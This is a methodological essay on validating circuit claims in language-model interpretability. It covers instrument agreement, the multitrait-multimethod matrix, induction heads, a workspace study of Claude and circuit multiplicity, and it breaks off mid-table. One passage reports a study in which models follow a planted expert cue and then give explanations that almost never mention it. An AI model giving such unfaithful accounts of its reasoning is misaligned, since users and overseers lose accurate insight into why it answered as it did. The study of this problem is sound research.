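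However, compensation causes false negatives by making an important head look unimportant. The claim fails for false positives, which are the danger when two instruments both give a positive result. In Makelov and colleagues' toy case, swapping part of an activation changed the output through a coordinate that is zero on all normal text. Because this dormant pathway is part of the weights, a weight analysis would find a strong connection from the swapped direction to the output and would seem to confirm the intervention's result. Both results would correctly show that the model can use this pathway, but would wrongly suggest that it does so on ordinary text.

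In practice, weight analysis may also depend on activations, as Wang and colleagues' copy scores do. Weight evidence complements ablation well when other components might compensate for the ablated one, but it is less useful for ruling out unused pathways or badly chosen units.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires at least two instruments from different families to largely agree on which components belong to the circuit. According to the page, any two instruments from different rows of its table are enough. But attribution patching and activation patching have separate rows and both belong to the causal family, so choosing by row allows a pair that the rule excludes.

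Distributed alignment search looks for directions that have the predicted effect when swapped. *Evidence Families* lists it as representational, but acknowledges that it also produces causal evidence. A researcher could therefore pair it with activation patching and count two families, even though a dormant pathway could mislead both methods. Counting families is a useful first check, but the researcher still needs to ask which errors the instruments share.

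### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have a way to detect shared errors from the results themselves. Two personality questionnaires might agree about who is sociable only because some people always choose high numbers. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

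Mechanistic Validity applies the idea to neural networks by treating circuits as the traits and instruments as the methods. Suppose a researcher uses patching to score all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small for the indirect-object task and again for the Greater-Than task, then does the same with weight analysis. The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of these four sets of scores. The numbers below are invented.

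| | Patching, indirect object | Patching, Greater-Than | Weights, indirect object | Weights, Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, indirect object | 1 | | | |
| Patching, Greater-Than | 0.75 | 1 | | |
| Weights, indirect object | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1 | |
| Weights, Greater-Than | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1 |

Most of the apparent agreement between patching and weight analysis on the indirect-object task is not specific to that task, because their correlation is 0.40 when both are applied to it and still about 0.31 when they are applied to different tasks. Someone who studied only the indirect-object task would see only the 0.40 and might report that the two instruments agree.

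The correlation of 0.31 may arise because the tasks use some of the same heads, or because both instruments favour heads with large outputs, whatever the task. The matrix can't distinguish between these explanations. But shared heads would not explain why the correlation between tasks rises from about 0.31 to 0.70 or more when the instrument stays the same. This rise is method bias, meaning that the scores depend heavily on the instrument. If the instruments were measuring task-specific circuits well, the two same-task correlations would be the highest in the table.

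Mechanistic Validity also requires measurements of different circuits to correlate more strongly when they use the same instrument than when they use different ones. This is a mistake, because an instrument with no method bias would give about equal correlations in the two cases and so would fail. Campbell and Fiske required same-trait correlations to exceed both kinds of different-trait correlation, but they did not require any method bias.

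AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, provide a real example of method bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. It tested whether two benchmarks agree more when they are meant to measure the same concept, such as reasoning or refusal, or when they share a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-answer tests of refusal.

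Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of social bias. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on a single benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. They caution that a model's general ability may influence many of the rankings, and that the benchmarks lack some of the combinations of concept and format that Campbell and Fiske's design requires. Their results don't directly concern circuits, but they show how easily agreement that comes from a shared method can be mistaken for agreement that comes from a shared subject.

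### Controls matched to a named rival

Researchers can also test for a shared error directly by running a control that has the suspected error but not the mechanism. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied this approach to the explanations language models give for their own answers.

The models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases and the third in about 6%. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue when the explanation doesn't mention it. Three kinds of evidence suggested that it does, but each had another possible interpretation and needed its own control.

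| Positive result | Rival explanation | Matched control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | These components matter for producing any text | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The advantage over random components was too weak to meet the required standard |
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifts the prediction by 0.194 | Any activations from another run would shift it | Activations from a run in which the cue names a different option | They shift it by 0.189 |
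| A direction in the activations predicts the cued option, and erasing it affects the explanation | The fitting procedure finds effective directions whatever the labels are | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | In Llama 3.2 3B, it reproduces 61–76% of the effect |

The last control shows why the rival explanation has to be specific. Eftekharizadeh also compared the fitted direction with random directions that matched the overall spread of the activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect in all three runs, so a researcher using only this control would have accepted the result. Although the comparison rules out that almost any edit of this kind would work, the fitting procedure might still find influential directions even when the labels are meaningless.

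The standard required the control's effect to be less than half the real one, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. None of the three main models met it. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, met it on one measure, but the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. Their size may therefore explain their greater effect. Eftekharizadeh had set the directions to equal length, but the resulting changes still differed in size because activations extend further along some directions than others.

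Even when a control fails, the explanation might use the cue through a route that none of the experiments tested. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence does not establish that the explanation uses the cue. The largest effect, in Llama 3.2 3B, was only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself.

Positive results from three kinds of instrument don't strengthen a claim if each result is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. A prior of 0.2 would stay at 0.2. For the Name Movers, one rival explanation is that patching any late head with a large output would lower the logit difference. A researcher could exclude it by showing that patching other heads in the same layers, whose outputs are similar in size, does not have this effect.

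### Induction heads

The best-known attempt to combine several kinds of evidence about a mechanism concerns induction heads. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "A" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. The paper measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Its six lines of evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of heads.

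| Evidence | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the heads form in the same short period of training in which in-context learning jumps | Coincidence, because the pattern recurs across models with more than one layer | A common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers |
| Architecture: a change that lets one-layer models form the heads also gives them in-context learning | In-context learning depending on a second layer for some other reason | Additional mechanisms in larger models |
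| Ablation: removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning | The heads being bystanders | Large models, which they did not test this way |
| Examples: heads that copy random sequences also help to translate or to match abstract patterns | The heads being able to copy only literally | How much in-context learning such heads account for |
| Weights: in small models without MLP layers, the matrices implement the matching and copying | The copying being an accident of the test texts | Models with MLP layers |
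| Continuity: the measurements look similar in small and large models | An obvious break between small and large models | A change that these measurements don't register |

The architecture experiment is a good example of choosing a test to exclude a rival. Timing alone can't separate induction heads from a more general ability to combine layers, because both may appear at once. A one-layer model has no layers to combine. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed how attention works so that the key for each token is a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

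new key(*j*) = *s* · key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · key(*j* − 1),

where the model learns *s* during training. This lets a single layer match a token by what came before it. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do. For these models, at least, the ability to combine layers can't be the common cause.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but medium and correlational for large models. They also found signs that GPT-2 implements induction differently, by shifting information about a token's position instead of copying information about the previous token. Similar behaviour in two models is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

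The timing, architecture and ablation evidence share one weakness, because all three depend on the same measure of in-context learning. Many researchers instead use the term to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this difference and expected the two abilities to correlate on average.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of a task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups overlap very little, but heads in each group tend to score high on the other group's measure. This correlation can make an ablation's results misleading. Removing the top induction heads seemed to harm learning from examples, but when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, the damage in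 models above 1 billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did considerable harm.

The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt's findings therefore challenge the idea that induction heads drive learning from examples, but they are compatible with much of what Olsson and colleagues measured. The agreement among three lines of evidence did not carry over to a different measure with the same name.

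Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads could therefore produce the early jump in in-context learning without producing most of the in-context learning at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had anticipated this possibility and considered their case stronger for the period of the jump than for the end of training.

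Later experiments support a role for induction heads within a narrower scope. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the size of the ablation can't explain the result. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but remained above chance.

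Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by adding short repeated sequences to the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the most active induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, and the largest relative drop was in models trained only on natural text. Models with more induction activity therefore didn't necessarily depend on it more. Some of the heads with the highest induction scores may also carry function vectors, so this ablation doesn't show which property mattered.

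The mechanistic-validity site's *Case Study* on induction heads gives the evidence the grade "Triangulated". That grade is reasonable for the claim that some heads complete repeated sequences by matching and copying, which behaviour, ablation and weights all support, but not for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The page also describes path patching as verifying the whole mechanism, although that method is not among Olsson and colleagues' six lines of evidence.

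Its multitrait-multimethod matrix is also weaker than it looks. The two "traits" are induction heads and non-induction heads, and the entries are words such as "high" and "low" instead of correlations. Non-induction heads are the heads that fail the test for induction heads, so a contrast between the two is almost guaranteed. A useful matrix would need a second mechanism, such as function-vector heads.

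### A "global workspace" in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers made a broader claim that relies on many experiments but few separate instruments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude models keep a small set of representations that the models can report, control and use for reasoning. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

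Their main instrument is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying this matrix by the one that produces the logits gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that lies far along the "soccer" direction tends to make the model say "soccer", now or later. The J-space consists of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

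Gurnee and colleagues use the same directions for reading and for intervening. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model said "rugby". These two results are less independent than they appear, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model says. We would therefore expect intervening on those directions to change what it says. They acknowledge that some relationship between the lens and verbal report follows from how they built the lens.

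They therefore looked for representations of the same concepts using a different method. They recorded activations on prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split each result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. After scaling both parts to the same size, they repeated the exchange with each. The new concept reached the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials when they exchanged the inside part and in 5% when they exchanged the outside part.

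Equal scaling rules out the explanation that the inside part worked better because its edit was larger, a problem that weakened Eftekharizadeh's one positive result. The comparison still isn't fully independent of the lens, because the lens also determined the split, and the inside part is by construction the part most closely tied to naming the concept. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged the outside part while holding the relevant J-space values fixed, and the remaining 5% effect disappeared. This supports their view that the outside part affects reports only by changing the J-space.

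Other experiments change the instructions instead of the activations. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the lens. Target concepts hardly ever appeared without an instruction. This manipulation is more independent, although the lens still provides the measurement. But the word in the instruction might simply prime the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Priming alone wouldn't explain why an instruction to ignore the concept reduced its presence, but the evidence for deliberate control is weaker than the citrus example suggests.

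Another lens provides only a partly independent check. The logit lens converts activations into tokens without correcting for changes between layers, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it finds much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers. This agreement is evidence that the averaging step didn't create the results. But both lenses use the same final matrix and describe activations in terms of single tokens, so both could miss a concept that no single token expresses.

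Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model's weights and report that J-lens directions connect more broadly to earlier and later parts of the model than other directions do. The connections to later parts are partly expected, because the lens measures effects that pass through those parts. The connections to earlier parts are more informative, because the lens does not use those parts.

The training experiment is probably the most independent, because researchers can measure its result without using the lens. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, even though they had not trained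 that behaviour directly.

A rival explanation is that any training on ethical statements makes a model behave better, whether or not it has a workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the new concepts from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared. This supports their account, but the test relies on the lens again. As a control for the rival explanation, researchers could train the model on the same principles in a form unrelated to being interrupted and compare the effects.

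Outside experts can notice errors that a research team has missed, but they may share the team's hypothesis. Anthropic invited responses from outside experts to get independent perspectives, and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Their questions may well have improved the experiments, but they also make the commentary more a part of the study's development than a separate test of its conclusion.

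## When instruments disagree

Wang and colleagues could explain why path patching and ablation disagreed about the Name Movers, because they also found the heads that compensate for the ablation. Researchers often have no such explanation. One instrument may be wrong, or both may be right but measure different things, such as what a head can do and what it does on ordinary text. There may also be no single mechanism to find, because several circuits fit the evidence equally well or the model handles different sentences in different ways.

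Mechanistic Validity's *How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* describes a case from the site's own work on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. A classifier that analyses weights and EAP, the gradient approximation to patching, picked sets of components with almost no overlap. The site reports the same failure for indirect object identification. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends treating such a result as a finding instead of choosing one instrument and discarding the other. That is sensible, but a researcher first has to know how much overlap to expect.

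### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check* counts 0.7 or more as strong agreement and anything below 0.1 as near zero, but it gives no chance level. If two instruments each picked *k* of *N* components at random, they would share *k*²/*N* on average, and the similarity would be about

*k* / (2*N* − *k*).

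Two random sets of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads share about 4.7 heads on average, which gives a similarity of 26/262, or 0.10. This is the same as the site's cut-off, so the site would class slightly more than half of such random pairs as weakly convergent. Only about 2% of these pairs share nine or more heads (a similarity of at least 0.21), so 0.21 would be a more reasonable minimum.

The similarity expected by chance is lower for smaller circuits. Two random sets of five heads have no head in common 84% of the time, compared with 0.3% for two random sets of 26. Zero overlap is therefore unsurprising between five-head circuits, but between 26-head circuits it would suggest that the two instruments pick out different kinds of heads, perhaps in different layers. The site doesn't give the sizes of its two circuits, so its value of about zero could be due to chance or to such a difference.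 Unequal sizes also limit the similarity. If a five-head circuit lies entirely within a 26-head one, the similarity is only 5/26, or 0.19.

High overlap needs a baseline too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 between circuits found with EAP-IG for different tasks in Gemma 2 models. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Two instruments could therefore agree strongly because both find components that matter for almost every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports lower averages, 0.30 to 0.66, for variants of a single task, but it compared edges, which usually overlap less than components. A researcher should compare any overlap both with random sets of the same size and with circuits for an unrelated task.

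Hanna and colleagues warned against judging a circuit by its overlap with another. In their experiments, the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the manually found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

### Why the shared components are a poor compromise

One way to resolve a disagreement is to keep only the components that both instruments detected, which is how the site defines its consensus circuit. But the less sensitive instrument then limits the result, because any component it misses is excluded, however clearly the other instrument detects it. Suppose a circuit has 26 heads, and path patching detects 24 of them while ablation detects only 10 because other heads compensate. The intersection can include at most 10 of the 26, and will include about 9 if the instruments' errors are unrelated.

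In GPT-2 Small, this rule could exclude the Name Movers, the best-supported heads in the circuit. Under the site's criterion, ablation evidence supports a head only if removing it lowers performance by at least 10%, but performance fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers. Keeping every component that either instrument picked would include too many, because the instrument with more false positives would then determine the result.

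The site also suggests a majority circuit of components that at least three instruments picked. Three of the five instruments in its table are causal, so a component could qualify on causal evidence alone. It would be more informative to list which instruments picked each component and what could have made the others miss it.

### Experiments that separate the causes

The site proposes further experiments to test three explanations for why the weight-based and attribution-based circuits differ. The last row of the table adds a fourth possibility, that there is no single mechanism, for which the site has no test.

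| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The weight classifier is wrong | Interchange interventions on both circuits | The weight-based circuit scores less than 0.05 above random vectors, and the EAP circuit scores much higher |
| EAP is wrong | Activation patching on the weight-based circuit | Patching has an effect of at least 10% of the full model's score |
| They answer different questions | Both experiments on both circuits | The weight-based circuit scores high on interchange but low on patching, while the EAP circuit has a large patching effect |
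| There is no single mechanism | Repeat each search with new sentences and settings, then test every circuit on the same sentences | Circuits from one instrument differ as much as circuits from the two instruments, but work equally well |

The site's experiments are all interventions, like EAP, so they aren't a neutral test between EAP and the weight classifier. If other heads compensate for a head in the weight-based circuit, patching may miss that head, as EAP did. Even if the weight classifier turns out to be wrong, EAP could be wrong too.

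Swapping part of an activation may change the answer when patching the whole activation does not. This result is expected if the two instruments measure different things, but it is also a warning sign. A likely reason for it is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described. In their toy case, replacing the whole activation has no effect because the coordinate that determines the output is zero on both texts. A researcher who relied on the partial swap would conclude that the heads carry the variable, even though the model doesn't use them for it.

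A better test would be to ablate the heads identified by weight analysis on other texts where they should matter. If a head's weights copy names but ablating it has no effect on the indirect-object task, researchers could find ordinary text where it attends to names and ablate it there. A clear effect would show that the weight analysis correctly identified an ability that the model doesn't need for the indirect-object task.

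### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied two instruments that seemed to address the same question. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and simple facts such as that Paris is in France. Causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors for "Paris", so the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers. The tracing effect is

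(*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noisy)),

where *p* is the probability of the right answer. A high value means that the restored layers carry the fact. They also edited the weights of one MLP layer with a method called ROME to make the model state a false fact instead. Developers of such methods had used tracing to decide which layers to edit, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

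Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit at that layer was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. One reason may be that the editing method, ROME, worked almost everywhere, with average scores above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing wasn't much more useful for other editing methods and goals, where layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

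Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter what the model says. An edit in one layer may override information from many others. They tested this interpretation by making the editing task more like tracing, with the same noisy input and the right answer as the target. If the two instruments had disagreed only because they measure different things, their results should now have matched closely. The relationship between the results became stronger, but tracing still explained only about 3% of additional variation in the editing results. The difference in what the instruments measure therefore explains some of the mismatch, but not most of it.

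Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give another reason to doubt that successful edits show where a model does something. They used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from false answers. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads, as a control, usually had no noticeable effect. Probing and intervention therefore appeared to agree.

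However, the directions came from the same activations used for the probes. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 selected using the probes. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. An edit can therefore succeed at heads that have no special connection with truthfulness, so a mismatch between the layers identified by editing and by tracing is not good evidence against tracing.

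### Disagreement within one family

We can't expect two instruments to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with itself. Méloux and colleagues showed that two versions of EAP-IG can return circuits that barely overlap. Mahale (2026) later varied far more choices at once in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. Mahale's question was whether two competent analysts would describe the model in the same way in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

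Mahale varied seven choices: the objective that guides the search, the ablation method, the altered sentences, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed used to select the sentences. Every option came from published software. All the searches used edge attribution, so the variation is entirely within the causal family of evidence. The study included no probes or weight analyses.

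A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. The main outcome was the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*)(*n*(*c*) − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *n*(*c*) is the number of analyses that lead to statement *c* and *N* is the total. Mahale preregistered a threshold of 0.20, and the result was 0.73. The analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers in 47.9% of cases, to late layers in 43.6% and to middle layers in the rest. Using one metric throughout lowered the flip rate to 0.59, and fixing any other single choice had less effect. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. At the median size of 200 edges, chance would give about 0.3%, so the circuits did have something in common.

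Much of the conflict between early and late layers comes from differences in circuit size. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 2,067 gave one with 10,000 edges, almost a third of the model's total. All of these circuits pointed to early layers, and they make up more than half of the early-layer attributions. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, the flip rate fell to 0.27, compared with 0.38 for random circuits. The 0.27 rate is the better estimate of how often analysts would disagree about location, but it is still above the preregistered threshold.

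The pool of circuits is also uneven. More than half of the planned analyses that ran found no circuit that met the threshold rule. One metric, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, almost never excluded a circuit, so 52% of the pool came from it. A third of all circuits had just 10 edges, and circuits that small picked the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. Disagreement among circuits that can't do the task reveals little about how the model does it. Even so, a researcher who finds no overlap between EAP and a weight classifier should first measure how much EAP circuits differ from one another.

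### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Perhaps we should not expect a search to find one unique circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that do the same task. Their method learns which edges to keep and sets all others to zero. It rewards circuits that can do the task alone and whose removal leaves the model unable to do it, and it penalizes reusing edges from earlier circuits. For the indirect-object task, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges in GPT-2. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, yet they shared only 96 edges, a similarity of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of these sizes would share.

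Their own removal test casts doubt on their conclusion that both circuits are already active when the model runs normally. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although nearly all of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a complete and independent mechanism in the normal model, it should have kept working. The two circuits may depend on a few shared edges, or the other remaining edges may interfere with the second circuit unless researchers remove them too. The intact model doesn't necessarily rely on a circuit just because that circuit can do the task when everything else is set to zero.

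Across 20 runs of the search, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, and 20 random circuits of about 930 edges each would almost certainly have no edge in common. This looks more like a small core with many interchangeable additions, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

They then reduced the core to three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This chain picked the right name in 86.7% of sentences. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With its query and key inputs cut off, the head probably attends equally to every token, which would lower John's logit more than Mary's because "John" occurs twice. The chain would then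 solve the task by a crude count of names, and its accuracy would be weak evidence about how GPT-2 normally solves it.

The model does not depend on any single edge in the chain, since removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, the search found no good circuit for the task as a whole, but it succeeded when they ran it separately on sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and it searches each template separately. Instruments may therefore sometimes disagree because researchers average over several mechanisms and treat the result as one.

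Conversely, different circuits can turn out to use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models lists of random words that ended by repeating the first five words. The models had to predict the word that had followed those five the first time. Some lists used common words and others rare ones. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for common and rare words differed, and those for rare words were larger.

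Edges found only with rare words improved performance across all frequency groups. If the differences reflected separate mechanisms, those edges should have helped mainly with rare words. A core of edges that appeared in most groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in most circuits, rather than all, also prevents a single poor search from emptying the core.

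Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different groups of components in six of these models, and the circuit tests detected the difference. Their negative result for word frequency is therefore more credible, although the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The tests also didn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

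Mahale argues that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. This is unsurprising for the small circuits that guess, but more interesting for the largest ones, which were about 95% accurate and still made unrelated errors. However, two damaged copies of one mechanism could also fail on different sentences, so running circuits on each other's sentences, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, is a more direct test of whether they implement different computations.

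### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied the same problem in a network small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Researchers can explain such a network by finding a circuit and then working out what its parts compute, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

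Neither approach gave a unique answer. The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had about 536 possible interpretations on average. When Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings onto the network that passed the causal tests perfectly. Their search was exhaustive, so the multiple answers come from the standard criteria failing to select one explanation, not from noise or poor optimisation. The percentage of acceptable explanations may differ in a language model, where the inputs are more varied and each explanation has more to account for, but a larger network also has many more candidate explanations.

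One response is to accept several explanations as long as they are useful. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to predict the network's behaviour or let researchers control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to prevent an error, since any circuit that allows the right intervention will do. It is less useful for finding out which of two procedures a model used to reach an answer, because explanations based on either procedure may make the same predictions on every input tested so far.

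The other reply is to add criteria until fewer explanations remain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) examines the usual criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which can conflict. A complete circuit has to include backup components, but these look unnecessary when a researcher tests for minimality. The paper also notes that the usual criteria don't favor explanations that use the same components for related tasks. Such a preference could help researchers choose between circuits for the indirect-object task. A circuit that also explained how GPT-2 Small copies names elsewhere would have support that the others lack. But models don't necessarily reuse components or work in the simplest way, so a simpler or more unified explanation could still be false.

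### The cost of certifying a circuit claim

Some claims about circuits are much cheaper to establish than others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions a researcher needs to limit the risk of a false claim to a chosen level α, such as 5%. On average, the number is at least

log(1/α) / *D*\*,

where *D*\* is the amount of information per intervention that distinguishes the model from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If no available experiment distinguishes them, *D*\* is zero and no amount of data can establish the claim.

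He and colleagues copied the outputs of a set of heads in a language model at the last token from one sentence into another. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then gave the first sentence's answer in more than 90% of cases. A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but has to rule out every single head and every pair to show that no smaller set is sufficient.

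He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set suffices, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, while ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The number of interventions also roughly quadruples when the distance between the success rate and the threshold halves. Measuring the success rate on a fixed set of sentences is riskier. With 100 sentences, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

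For a circuit as large as Wang and colleagues', proving by exhaustive search that no smaller one works is infeasible, because GPT-2 Small has more than 10²⁷ possible sets of 25 heads. Claiming to have found *the* circuit is just as demanding, since it requires ruling out all the alternatives.

A narrower question can have a unique answer. He and colleagues tested which heads were enough to carry the answer at the last token of the indirect-object task while the rest of the model ran normally. In GPT-2 Small, no single head or pair was enough, but some set of three was. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random seeds, exactly one pair was enough. These results don't contradict the 26-head circuit, because the chosen heads only had to do this one part of the task.

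## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Researchers have no verified account of GPT-2 Small's mechanisms to check their conclusions against. To test whether combining several instruments gives the right answer more often than using the best one alone, they need a system whose mechanism they already know because someone designed or planted it. None of the studies below directly compares the accuracy of a combined verdict about a mechanism with that of the verdict from each instrument alone, but several come close enough to be informative.

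### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran seven standard neuroscience analyses on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated starting up each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour of the chip.

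| Method | What it reported | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types, such as inverters and transistors that hold a state | There is one physical type, and the groups mix local and global structure |
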